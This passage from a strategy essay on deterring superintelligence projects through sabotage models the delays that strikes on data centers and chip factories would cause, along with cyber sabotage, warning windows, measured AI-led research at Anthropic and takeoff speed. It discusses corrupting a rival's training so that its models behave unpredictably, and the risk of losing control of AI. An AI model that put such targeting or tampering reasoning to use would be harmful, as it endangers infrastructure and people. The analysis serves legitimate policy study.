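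Ukraine and Russia attacked each other's data centers that autumn. In October, the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point said its drones had disabled several modules of a data center in Russia's Kaluga region, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The site is the largest data center of the Russian technology company Yandex, with a design capacity of 63 MW. Fire Point had an interest in reporting success, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* also describes parts of the campus as offline after the second strike in two days. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a further hit, at Vladimir. On October 19, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a site of the Ukrainian telecommunications company Datagroup. The company said it could not restore operations there,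 according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

Russian companies were less able than Amazon to make up for lost computing capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the strikes on Yandex and the bank Sber hurt an industry that was already struggling to get chips and electricity. The same damage delays a project longer if its owner has no spare capacity and cannot easily buy replacements.

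These attacks are good evidence that weapons can reach a data center and ruin it, but weaker evidence about what sabotage would do to a project to build superintelligence. The sites were fairly small, and Kaluga's 63 MW is less than a quarter of the computing power that Cottier and Bye estimated for Horinger. The attackers were also already at war and within drone range of their targets. A Chinese strike on a data center in Tennessee would have to cross an ocean, and it would probably start a war.

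### A model of strikes on compute

An analyst has built a quantitative model of how long attacks on American and Chinese compute would delay either country as a whole. The model starts from the amount of effective compute a state needs to train a certain AI, such as one that can replace human AI researchers, or a superintelligence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as chips, so a new algorithm that gets the same performance from half the computation doubles the effective compute of every existing chip.

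The analyst then forecasts how much compute each country will have and how it will be spread among sites, using a published forecast of chip growth and data from Epoch AI. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, based on two estimates from ChinaTalk. Its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike because the analyst expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and rented capacity abroad. The analyst uses a separate model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much algorithms will improve as compute grows. The analyst then removes part of the compute, runs the forecast again, and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

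The effect of sabotage depends on how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the supply chain, and whether it strikes once or repeatedly.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centers | The largest sites, with 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against the supply chain | Factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in development |
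| Medium | Both of these, once | About the same peak delay, which holds up better for later strikes |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

Overall, the analyst estimates that sabotage would delay a project by one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the estimated delay is no more than three years in any scenario.

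Even delaying a project by several years would take a large operation. A few dozen sites hold most of a country's compute, and the analyst conservatively counts several dozen targets, including factories. Each target may consist of several buildings that the attacker would have to disable separately. The attacker would also have to do this to a nuclear power without starting a nuclear war.

### Why the damage washes out

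A strike on data centers achieves so little in the model because most of the compute a growing country will use has not been built yet. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, adding 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. An attacker destroys 90 units, but the country goes on building as planned. After one year it has 110 units instead of 200, a serious loss, but after three years it has 710 instead of 800 and is only about two months behind schedule.

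By contrast, an attack on chip production puts the country further behind the longer it has to wait for the compute it needs. If the attacker permanently blocks 90 percent of new chip production, the country keeps its 100 units but adds only 10 in the first year and 20 in the second. The table gives the delay for projects of three sizes.

| Compute the project needs | Time to get it without an attack | Delay if 90% of existing chips are lost | Delay if 90% of new chips are lost | Delay if both are lost |
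|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 units | 2 months | 10 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| 200 units | 12 months | 6 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 800 units | 36 months | 2 months | 38 months | 40 months |

Destroying data centers does the most harm to a project that almost has the compute it needs. Destroying factories does the most harm to a project that is still years away, when a government has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. Destroying both adds only two months to the longest delay in the table, but the delay no longer depends on when the attacker strikes. The strike model shows the same pattern with much more detailed calculations.

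The table leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten the delay by reducing the compute a project needs. If the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, the historical rate RAND gives for language models, the 40-month delay would fall to about 16 months. This assumes that algorithms improve as quickly after the attack as before it. They would probably improve more slowly, since researchers need compute for their experiments, and the strike model allows for this. But a state that had begun an intelligence recursion might improve its algorithms much faster than the historical rate. Algorithms found before the attack would also survive on any backup, even if the chips were destroyed.

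### Giving the surviving compute to one company

A government under attack can also reallocate its remaining compute. Normally several companies share a country's compute, and each uses part of its share to serve customers. In the strike model, the government can reassign nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and nine-tenths of any added later, to the leading AI company for research and development only.

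A government could offset an attack by giving most of the surviving compute to its leading company. Suppose that company owns 20 of the country's 100 units of compute and uses 12 of them for research. An attack destroys 80 units, and the government gives the company 18 of the remaining 20, all for research. The company now has 50% more research compute than before the attack. These numbers are invented, but in the strike model, concentrating compute this way nearly offsets a medium strike. After a minimal strike on the supply chain, the leading company can end up with more research compute than it would have had in peacetime. The analyst gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that is meant to slow American AI but frightens Washington into concentrating its chips.

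The transfer would take compute away from other companies, and businesses that rely on AI would lose the service. A government that believed its survival was at stake might accept those losses, but it would need legal powers and some time to organize the transfer. It would also have to be sure that the leading company could use chips designed and installed for someone else. In the model, the transfer happens in the same month as the attack, which is probably too fast.

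### Supply chains and the difference between the two countries

Ten or fewer factories make and package the most advanced AI chips. The analyst estimates that destroying them would prevent more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory chips and chip-making machines escaped damage. This strongly supports the view that the supply chain is fragile, but that fragility helps the United States much more than China.

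American companies buy most of the output of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer at the center of the supply chain, but Chinese AI also depends heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes. Attacking TSMC would therefore damage China's own AI industry. China would also have to destroy many more data centers than the United States would, with armed forces less able to strike across an ocean. If the United States retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind than it started. The analyst considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible for these reasons, and an American one very difficult.

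This is awkward for a proposal that relies on the follower to restrain the leader. If the United States is ahead, the state that has more need to threaten sabotage is less able to carry it out by force.

China has other ways to reach American projects. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 investigation that drew on former cyber operatives and executives who build data centers, found the American supply chain "highly exposed to adversary espionage and denial operations". According to the investigation, the United States buys key data center components from Chinese manufacturers, and someone could tamper with many of these components. China could also withhold supplies, but the strike model's author expects this to have less effect because the United States could get rare earth minerals from Australia and Canada or mine more of its own.

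China could use a compromised component to do damage without firing a missile, but only if the component were already installed and undetected. An importer that became suspicious could inspect its equipment or change suppliers, although either would take time. China's position as a supplier is therefore more useful for one surprise attack than for a threat that must stay credible for years.

### What the estimate depends on

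The most important assumption in the strike model is that the country under attack keeps building at the planned pace. The analyst acknowledges that private investors might refuse to pay for data centers that a rival has shown it can destroy. The government would then have to supply the money. The Gulf offers some evidence about investors. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the lasting damage to Amazon's sites has added a large new risk for American companies considering investments there. OpenAI had agreed to become the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by September, though the strikes may not be the reason. If attacks drive investors away and no government replaces them, the delay will be longer than the model's estimate.

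Other assumptions favor the attacker. The model takes the share of compute destroyed, up to 90 percent, as given, whether or not an air force or a missile force could achieve it. Air defenses would stop some weapons, and others would miss. The count of targets also includes only known sites. If a rival has compute that nobody has found, the attacker will destroy a smaller share than it thinks.

The model covers only compute. An attacker might achieve more by targeting the power supply, for example, and recovery would then depend on how quickly the owner could repair the grid or bring in generators. The model also assumes that AI speeds up research on AI. Without that feedback, algorithms would improve more slowly and lost compute would matter for longer.

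These uncertainties are large enough that a delay of one year and a delay of five are both plausible, but neither would be permanent. To prevent a determined state from ever reaching superintelligence, an attacker would have to keep destroying the state's data centers as it built them, and such a campaign would be hard to distinguish from a war.

### Stuxnet and sabotage by software

A less violent attack might last longer because the victim does not know about it. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and was discovered by security researchers in 2010. In MIRI's April 2025 essay, David Abecassis uses Stuxnet as a warning against expecting too much from sabotage. The attack succeeded, but it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

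Abecassis expects AI hardware to be harder to damage in this way than centrifuges. A country's chips come in different designs and belong to different companies, so an attack that works on one data center may fail on the next. Operators who noticed chips failing could also turn off the power before the attack spread far. Stuxnet targeted a single plant with one type of machine, and the 11 percent figure comes from those favorable conditions.

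An attacker could instead interfere with a model's training. Developers continually measure a model's performance while they train it, so they would probably notice the damage. They could then resume training from the last good copy. They would lose the work done since that copy was saved, and they would lose more if they did not notice the damage at once.

Repeated sabotage adds up, but it does not necessarily stop a project. Suppose each act of sabotage costs the project d months of work and the attacker can manage one every r months. The project then advances at

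1 − d/r

of its normal speed. If the attacker destroys three months of work once a year, the project runs at 75 percent of normal speed, and two years of remaining work take two years and eight months. Progress stops only if each attack destroys as much work as the project can do before the next one.

Abecassis saw something similar in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, in which players represented governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development. Such games mostly show what informed people expect, because players follow rules that someone has written, but they are still a useful check on the assumption that sabotage would end a project.

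Cyberattacks also tend to become harder to repeat, and a rival's second year of sabotage could be much harder than its first. An attack that relies on an unknown software flaw reveals the flaw, which the victim can then repair. The strike model's author expects that after a few serious incidents, companies would disconnect their most sensitive data centers from outside networks, divide their researchers into separate groups and screen employees more carefully.

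AI models that can find software flaws help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use them to replace the flaws it has already used, and a company can use them to search its own software before an attacker does. The defender knows its own systems better, but it has to fix every flaw it finds and test each fix, while an attacker may need only one flaw that remains open. In the short run, these models probably make projects more vulnerable. In the long run, they should most help whoever has the better AI and applies it thoroughly, which would usually be the leading state, the one MAIM is meant to restrain.

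### The cost and limits of hardening

Hardening a project means protecting it against attack. Better computer security is the quickest way to do this, since a company can introduce much of it without new buildings. Underground construction is slow, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as one reason states will remain vulnerable.

If an ordinary data center takes 18 months to build and an underground one takes three to five times as long, the underground one would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. Waiting for it would set the state back three to six years. An attack would cause an estimated delay of one to five years, according to the strike model. A state that put its whole project underground before starting could therefore lose as much time as if it had built on the surface and been bombed.

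A state can, however, run its present data centers on the surface while it builds protected ones for later. It can also protect only what it could not replace, such as copies of its best models and a data center large enough to continue the most important research. The slowness of underground construction is therefore good reason to think that projects will be vulnerable for the next few years, but little reason to think they will remain so.

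Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE was considering underground data centers six months after the Iranian strikes. A buried data center would still depend on the surface for power, cooling and new chips, so an attacker might disable it without reaching the computers. That damage is usually easier to repair than a destroyed building full of chips.

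Partial hardening could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* says the situation would be dangerously unstable if leading AI projects became so resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage that only the threat of missile attack was left. This is more likely because computer security and staff screening work sooner than underground construction. They protect against the mild measures on the escalation ladder, so a rival could lose those options first and still have its missiles.

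A state that cannot protect its data centers might threaten to retaliate against whoever attacks them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the lack of a clear American position on this "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". It recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if a foreign state steals AI models or attacks AI infrastructure. Under its proposal, a detailed internal plan would remain largely secret, and a shorter, vaguer public statement would warn adversaries. Such threats do not make a data center harder to sabotage, and they work only if the victim can tell who attacked it. They might still discourage minor sabotage, which a rival might otherwise regard as nearly risk-free.

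### Whether a delay is enough to deter

Abecassis concludes that sabotage would delay a project but not prevent it from succeeding, and that the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will. Rivals would have to threaten things the state values outside AI. That would change MAIM from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment and raise the risk of escalation.

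If sabotage only delays a project, two terms change in the inequality given earlier for a state's decision, (1 − s) × V > C + P. Instead of the probability that sabotage defeats the project, s becomes the probability that the prize disappears during the delay, because a rival wins it first or governments agree to stop. The project's cost, C, now includes replacing whatever the attacker destroyed. If the prize, V, is worth 100 times the project's original cost, sabotage triples that cost, and there is no further punishment, P, the project is still worthwhile as long as s is below 97 percent.

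Defenders of the proposal can reply that sabotage does not have to be decisive to deter. A project that loses years of work, has to move underground and then cannot trust its own models may look like a bad investment even if it would eventually succeed. This argument is most persuasive when the government is cautious. Abecassis accepts that leaders are often averse to risk and might give up a project they were nearly certain to lose, even if the possible prize was large enough in theory to justify the gamble. But the same leaders might take risks they would normally avoid if they believed a rival was about to win.

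Delay matters most to a state that others could overtake while it rebuilds, so its effect depends on the size of the state's lead. The lost time is a better deterrent than the expense of hardening, which is probably not decisive on its own. Amazon's planned capital spending in a single year was $220 billion, and a government that expected lasting dominance would be willing to spend more than a company.

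Distrust of one's own models could have a more lasting effect than either. If a saboteur has secretly altered the data or software used to train an AI, the developer may not know which earlier version is safe to restore. A government would hesitate to let such an AI control weapons or design its successor, even if it passed every test. A rival could create the same doubt without tampering with anything, just by showing that it had been inside the developer's network.

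Relying on this has two problems. A government in a hurry might use the AI anyway. Tampering could also make an AI behave in ways that neither its developer nor the saboteur intended, which would increase the danger of losing control of it. That danger is one of the reasons rivals have for sabotage, so a saboteur who feared an uncontrolled AI would do better to stop the training than to corrupt it.

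The effect a threat needs to have also depends on how long it has to last. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, but says it could slow the most advanced projects for a while. The proposal needs MAIM to last only some years, so a delay of one to five years could be useful. Delaney set a lower standard, a delay of at least six months, when estimating the chance that China would act effectively.

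If a rival has to carry out its threat, deterrence has failed, even if the resulting delay is useful. The two countries get their extra years in the middle of a conflict, each more suspicious of the other than before. The strike model analysis describes relying on military strikes for an indefinite stalemate as very risky, and recommends more research on milder measures. For instance, cyberattacks alone might make companies unwilling to hand their research over to AI, or the prospect of economic sanctions might restrain national leaders. Nobody has yet made a comparable estimate of how much delay those measures would cause.

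## How fast AI may improve for a threat to work

Sabotage has to take effect before a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, so takeoff must be slow enough to leave time to act. Takeoff must also be fast enough for one state to pull far ahead. Otherwise, states' only reason for sabotage is the fear of losing control of AI.

Rivals can have a motive for sabotage even if AI progress is not explosive. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and they argue that a recursion, in which AI does AI research, could outpace rivals even without an explosion. Most of the doubt about timing therefore concerns very fast progress.

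### A window of nine months and one of two

A state's reaction time is the time it needs to notice a rival's project, decide how to respond and disable the project. For the threat to work, the reaction time has to be shorter than the warning window. Suppose an intelligence service needs two months to notice that a rival has crossed a red line, the government needs one month to decide what to do, and the attack takes three months to prepare and carry out. The reaction time is then six months. These numbers and the two warning windows that follow are invented.

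If the warning window is nine months, the attack takes effect three months before the rival would have gained its advantage, so it would still arrive in time if the service noticed two months late. If the window is two months, the service needs all of it to notice, and the attack comes four months too late. A rival that expects the attack to come too late has little reason to fear the threat.

Preparation can shorten the reaction time. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber units need little justification to develop attacks on AI data centers, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job even when the stakes are low. A state that already had hidden access to a project might need three weeks to notice the crossing, one week to decide and two weeks to disable the project. Those six weeks would fit into a two-month window but leave hardly any time to check whether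 the alarm was correct.

A minor attack can also delay a project long enough for a major one. Suppose a cyberattack is ready one month after the crossing and sets the project back five months. The two-month window grows to seven months, so a more destructive attack in the sixth month is no longer too late. This also supports using a ladder of escalating measures, although the first attack would alert the rival, which could use the extra months to protect its project.

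The warning window and the takeoff may differ in length. Outsiders may not be able to recognize recursive self-improvement until some time after it begins. The rival could gain a decisive advantage after reaching superintelligence, because it still has to build and deploy weapons, or before, if a weaker AI is enough.

### Fully autonomous research as a red line

Hendrycks's example of a red line, which MIRI's essay quotes, is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". This line would let companies sell AI services and use AI to assist their research, but it would forbid the activity that "Superintelligence Strategy" considers the most likely route to superintelligence.

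In the same essay, Abecassis objects that this is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". He borrows from nuclear policy the idea of a breakout distance, the gap between a permitted civilian program and a bomb. An AI that writes software by itself is acceptable, but the same AI might soon produce a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. With so short a distance, a rival would need extremely good monitoring and a very fast response.

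His other objection is that a state can cross the line gradually. Deterrence scholars call this salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes many small steps, none large enough to justify a response. AI companies could do it unintentionally, since each new model takes over a little more of their research. Delaney adds that the United States could do it on purpose, by slowly adding compute and enlarging its training runs so that China never sees a clear jump.

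A simple formula shows how much a project could gain while staying on the permitted side. If AI does a share a of the research in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project advances

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast as before. When people still do 10 percent of the work, research goes ten times as fast, the same speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate a recursion. The formula ignores shortages of compute, which would reduce the gain. Even so, a ban on full autonomy would permit projects that are nearly as dangerous, and a government could keep a few people involved just to comply.

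Hendrycks and colleagues say that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion. If researchers study each new design closely before the AI builds it, the project is slower and rivals have more time. If they approve everything within minutes, the project is effectively autonomous. A foreign government would have trouble telling which was happening.

A state could instead forbid models capable of autonomous research, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Abecassis argues that this ban would catch many ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research as well. He also points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that they can improve a finished model considerably with further training and better software around it. Governments could also draw the line much earlier,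 at chips or compute, but that would restrict far more AI development.

### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems inclined to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would cause one of its jets to be shot down, but it would probably act more boldly if it knew that nobody would shoot.

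The reply concedes that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. It recommends that governments start with a loosely defined line and keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments. It also argues that the threat can be useful without stopping a project altogether, because a state that expects sabotage if it attempts a recursion may choose slower and less risky methods.

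The comparisons with cyberattacks and aircraft are only partly convincing. Taking down another country's power grid is a deliberate act, and a pilot knows which direction leads away from the border. An AI company moves toward the line by gradually improving its products, as part of ordinary business. A cautious government might want to keep its companies far from the line but would not know which of their activities to restrict.

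Vagueness also slows down the state making the threat, because its officials have to agree that the rival has crossed the line. In the nine-month example, a government that argued for five months instead of one would have a reaction time of ten months and would act a month too late. Dialogue is the more useful half of the reply because, if two governments have already agreed which developments are intolerable, each spends less time deciding and has a clearer idea of what to avoid.

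### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. These estimates allow a rough check on how gradual the crossing is. Claude led under 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August.

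IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

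By the proposal's definition, Anthropic had not begun a recursion, but it had moved much closer to one in six months. If the AI-led share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90 percent around the end of 2027. But growth of this kind often follows an S-shaped curve. If the ratio of AI-led work to other work keeps multiplying as it did between February and August, the share will reach 90 percent in about February 2027. Both projections are reasonable and use the same two figures, yet they differ by about ten months, which is more than the longer warning window above.

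Neither projection gives a date for crossing the red line. The share of fully autonomous work was zero in August, so there is no trend to extend. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings, which cover only Anthropic. The company expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged them to.

A dispute over a different threshold shows how hard it is to judge when gradual progress has passed one, even from inside the company. Anthropic has thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August, in the public version of a report, that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97.

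METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra and the reviewers had the company's cooperation or worked with colleagues who did. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge whether a threshold had been crossed from stolen messages and satellite images, and then decide whether to attack.

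### Eleven weeks inside one company

METR's investigation also gives some idea of how long it takes to notice a change of pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks investigating between August and October 2026. The team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, compute use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

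The result is still uncertain. Lorica reports the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations.

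Eleven weeks is longer than a two-month window. A spy agency would watch a rival continuously, so it would not start from nothing as METR did, but it would also see much less. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are counted, so a state that relied on public releases could miss it.

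### What longer tasks imply

METR also measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

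If time horizons double every four months, they nearly triple during a six-month reaction time. If a government decided to act on a model with a horizon of 20 hours, its rival would have one with a horizon of about 57 hours by the time the attack took effect. Intelligence about a project's abilities therefore goes out of date while the government is acting on it, even if no recursion has begun.

METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the doubling time is four months, an error of that size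 shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by nearly five months.

It is also unclear which time horizon would mean that AI can replace researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to predict when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does. Replacing researchers is harder still, because researchers also have to decide what is worth studying.

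AI is weaker at deciding which research to pursue. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming by automatically rewarding correct answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress on tasks that are hard to verify may not have sped up as much.

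AI research judgment is nonetheless improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that stopped real research sessions at difficult moments and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude did at least as well 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This does not contradict METR's finding, because choosing the next step is a smaller task than choosing a research program.

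If research judgment is the last thing AI learns, people may go on choosing research directions long after AI does nearly everything else. A red line at full automation would still permit such a project, even though it would be very fast. Once AI could make those choices too, the remaining step to full autonomy might take very little time.

### From automated research to superintelligence

These measurements all concern how soon AI might automate research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates that from how fast AI would improve afterwards. METR's findings convinced him that full automation was much nearer than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

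Published estimates of how long takeoff would last vary widely. Hendrycks and Khoja gave their range of months to years in response to Abecassis's worry that a recursion might take only days or weeks. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if that pace continued, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, roughly a year and a half.

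By November, the same group thought AI progress was ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

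The main disagreement is about whether improvements in AI speed up further improvement. In Davidson's three-step loop, better AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. The loop accelerates only if each round of improvement makes the next one come faster, even with a fixed amount of compute.

Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate improvement in AI recently produced a great deal more research work. The second is less certain because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strictest theories, under which extra labor is nearly useless without extra compute. But a shortage of compute could slow progress later, and some new algorithms may emerge only in much larger training runs. The third step looks a little stronger than before. He concludes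 that acceleration could "still go either way", and that AI progress would become two to three times faster after full automation even without acceleration.

Suppose superintelligence requires five years of progress at today's pace, and automated research at first doubles that pace.

| What happens to the pace | Time for all five years' worth | Time for the last three years' worth |
|---|---|---|
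| It falls by a fifth after each year's worth of progress | 49 months | 36 months |
| It stays at twice today's pace | 30 months | 18 months |
| It doubles after each year's worth of progress | 12 months | Less than 3 months |

All three projects look the same for the first six months, during which each makes a year's worth of progress. In the fastest case, a rival that needs six months to react can act in time if it recognizes the recursion at the start. If it does so only after those six months, it has slightly less than six months left and is too late. A one-year takeoff may therefore be too short for the threat to work if the crossing into recursion is gradual.

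Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This favors the faster cases, but Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, and a year may not extend far beyond full automation. The four-month doubling time and the rise from 1 to 26 percent both describe people and AI working together, and measurements made while people still direct the research can't show how it will go without them.

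Forecasts of when research will be automated have also changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Other informed people still disagree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI taking over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and many others remained skeptical.

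A forecast that shifts by about a year in three months is a poor basis for deciding when to start preparing an attack. A government that waits for its experts to agree may run out of warning time. If a government assumes the warning will be short, it has to gain access to its rivals' data centers and decide how it would use that access while humans still do most of the rivals' research.

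## How large the leader's advantage may be

A state has little reason to sabotage a rival whose AI is only slightly better than its own. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the difference will ever be much larger. In 2025 they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, with AI improving at "a digestible pace". If that continues until superintelligence, Chinese AI will stay nearly as good as American AI, and neither country will dominate the other.

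Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two countries are probably only months apart, but reply that a state that automates its AI research could achieve in those months what used to take years, and leave its rivals far behind. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for this. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written about doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month".

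### How a six-month lead becomes five years

The size of the gap depends on the lead, L, in years, and on s, which here means the factor by which a recursion speeds up the leader's research. Capability can be measured in years of progress at the old pace. When the recursion begins, the follower is L years behind and goes on at the old pace. After t years, the leader has made s × t years' worth of progress and the follower t years' worth, so the gap has grown from L to

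L + (s − 1) × t.

The follower needs L years to reach the level at which the recursion began. Setting t = L gives

capability gap = s × L.

A six-month lead amounts to one year of progress if research goes twice as fast, and five years if it goes ten times as fast. Doing a decade's research in a month would be a 120-fold speedup, which would turn the same lead into 60 years of progress. The leader would probably run short of compute or of things to discover long before that.

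If the follower then starts a recursion of its own at the same speed, the gap stops growing, so s × L is the largest gap the leader can expect. Suppose a government could not tolerate a gap of three years. A leader that is six months ahead and doubles its pace never reaches that gap. If its research goes ten times as fast, it reaches the gap in a little over three months, which leaves little time for sabotage.

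The speedup is unlikely to be constant. If the leader's research starts at twice the old pace and rises steadily to ten times over the six months, the average is six times and the gap is three years. If the follower repeats the leader's path six months later, the gap at any moment is whatever the leader has achieved in the past six months, so it widens while research accelerates and narrows when it slows.

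Progress might also level off at some ceiling. The follower would then reach it six months after the leader, and the gap would close. During those six months, the leader could try to make its temporary superiority permanent, for example by disabling the follower's project. The lead would also shrink if the follower stole the leader's work, and grow if the leader had more compute.

### What evaluators measured in 2026

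Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a similar lead when it tested DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out some eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old.

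The two estimates differ because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests that had never been fully public, so developers could not easily have trained on the answers. V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, which is too close to the maximum to show which model is better. On a private programming test, however, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

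Old tests therefore tend to make the follower look close. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of tests, because each test belongs to the period when it was designed. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising.

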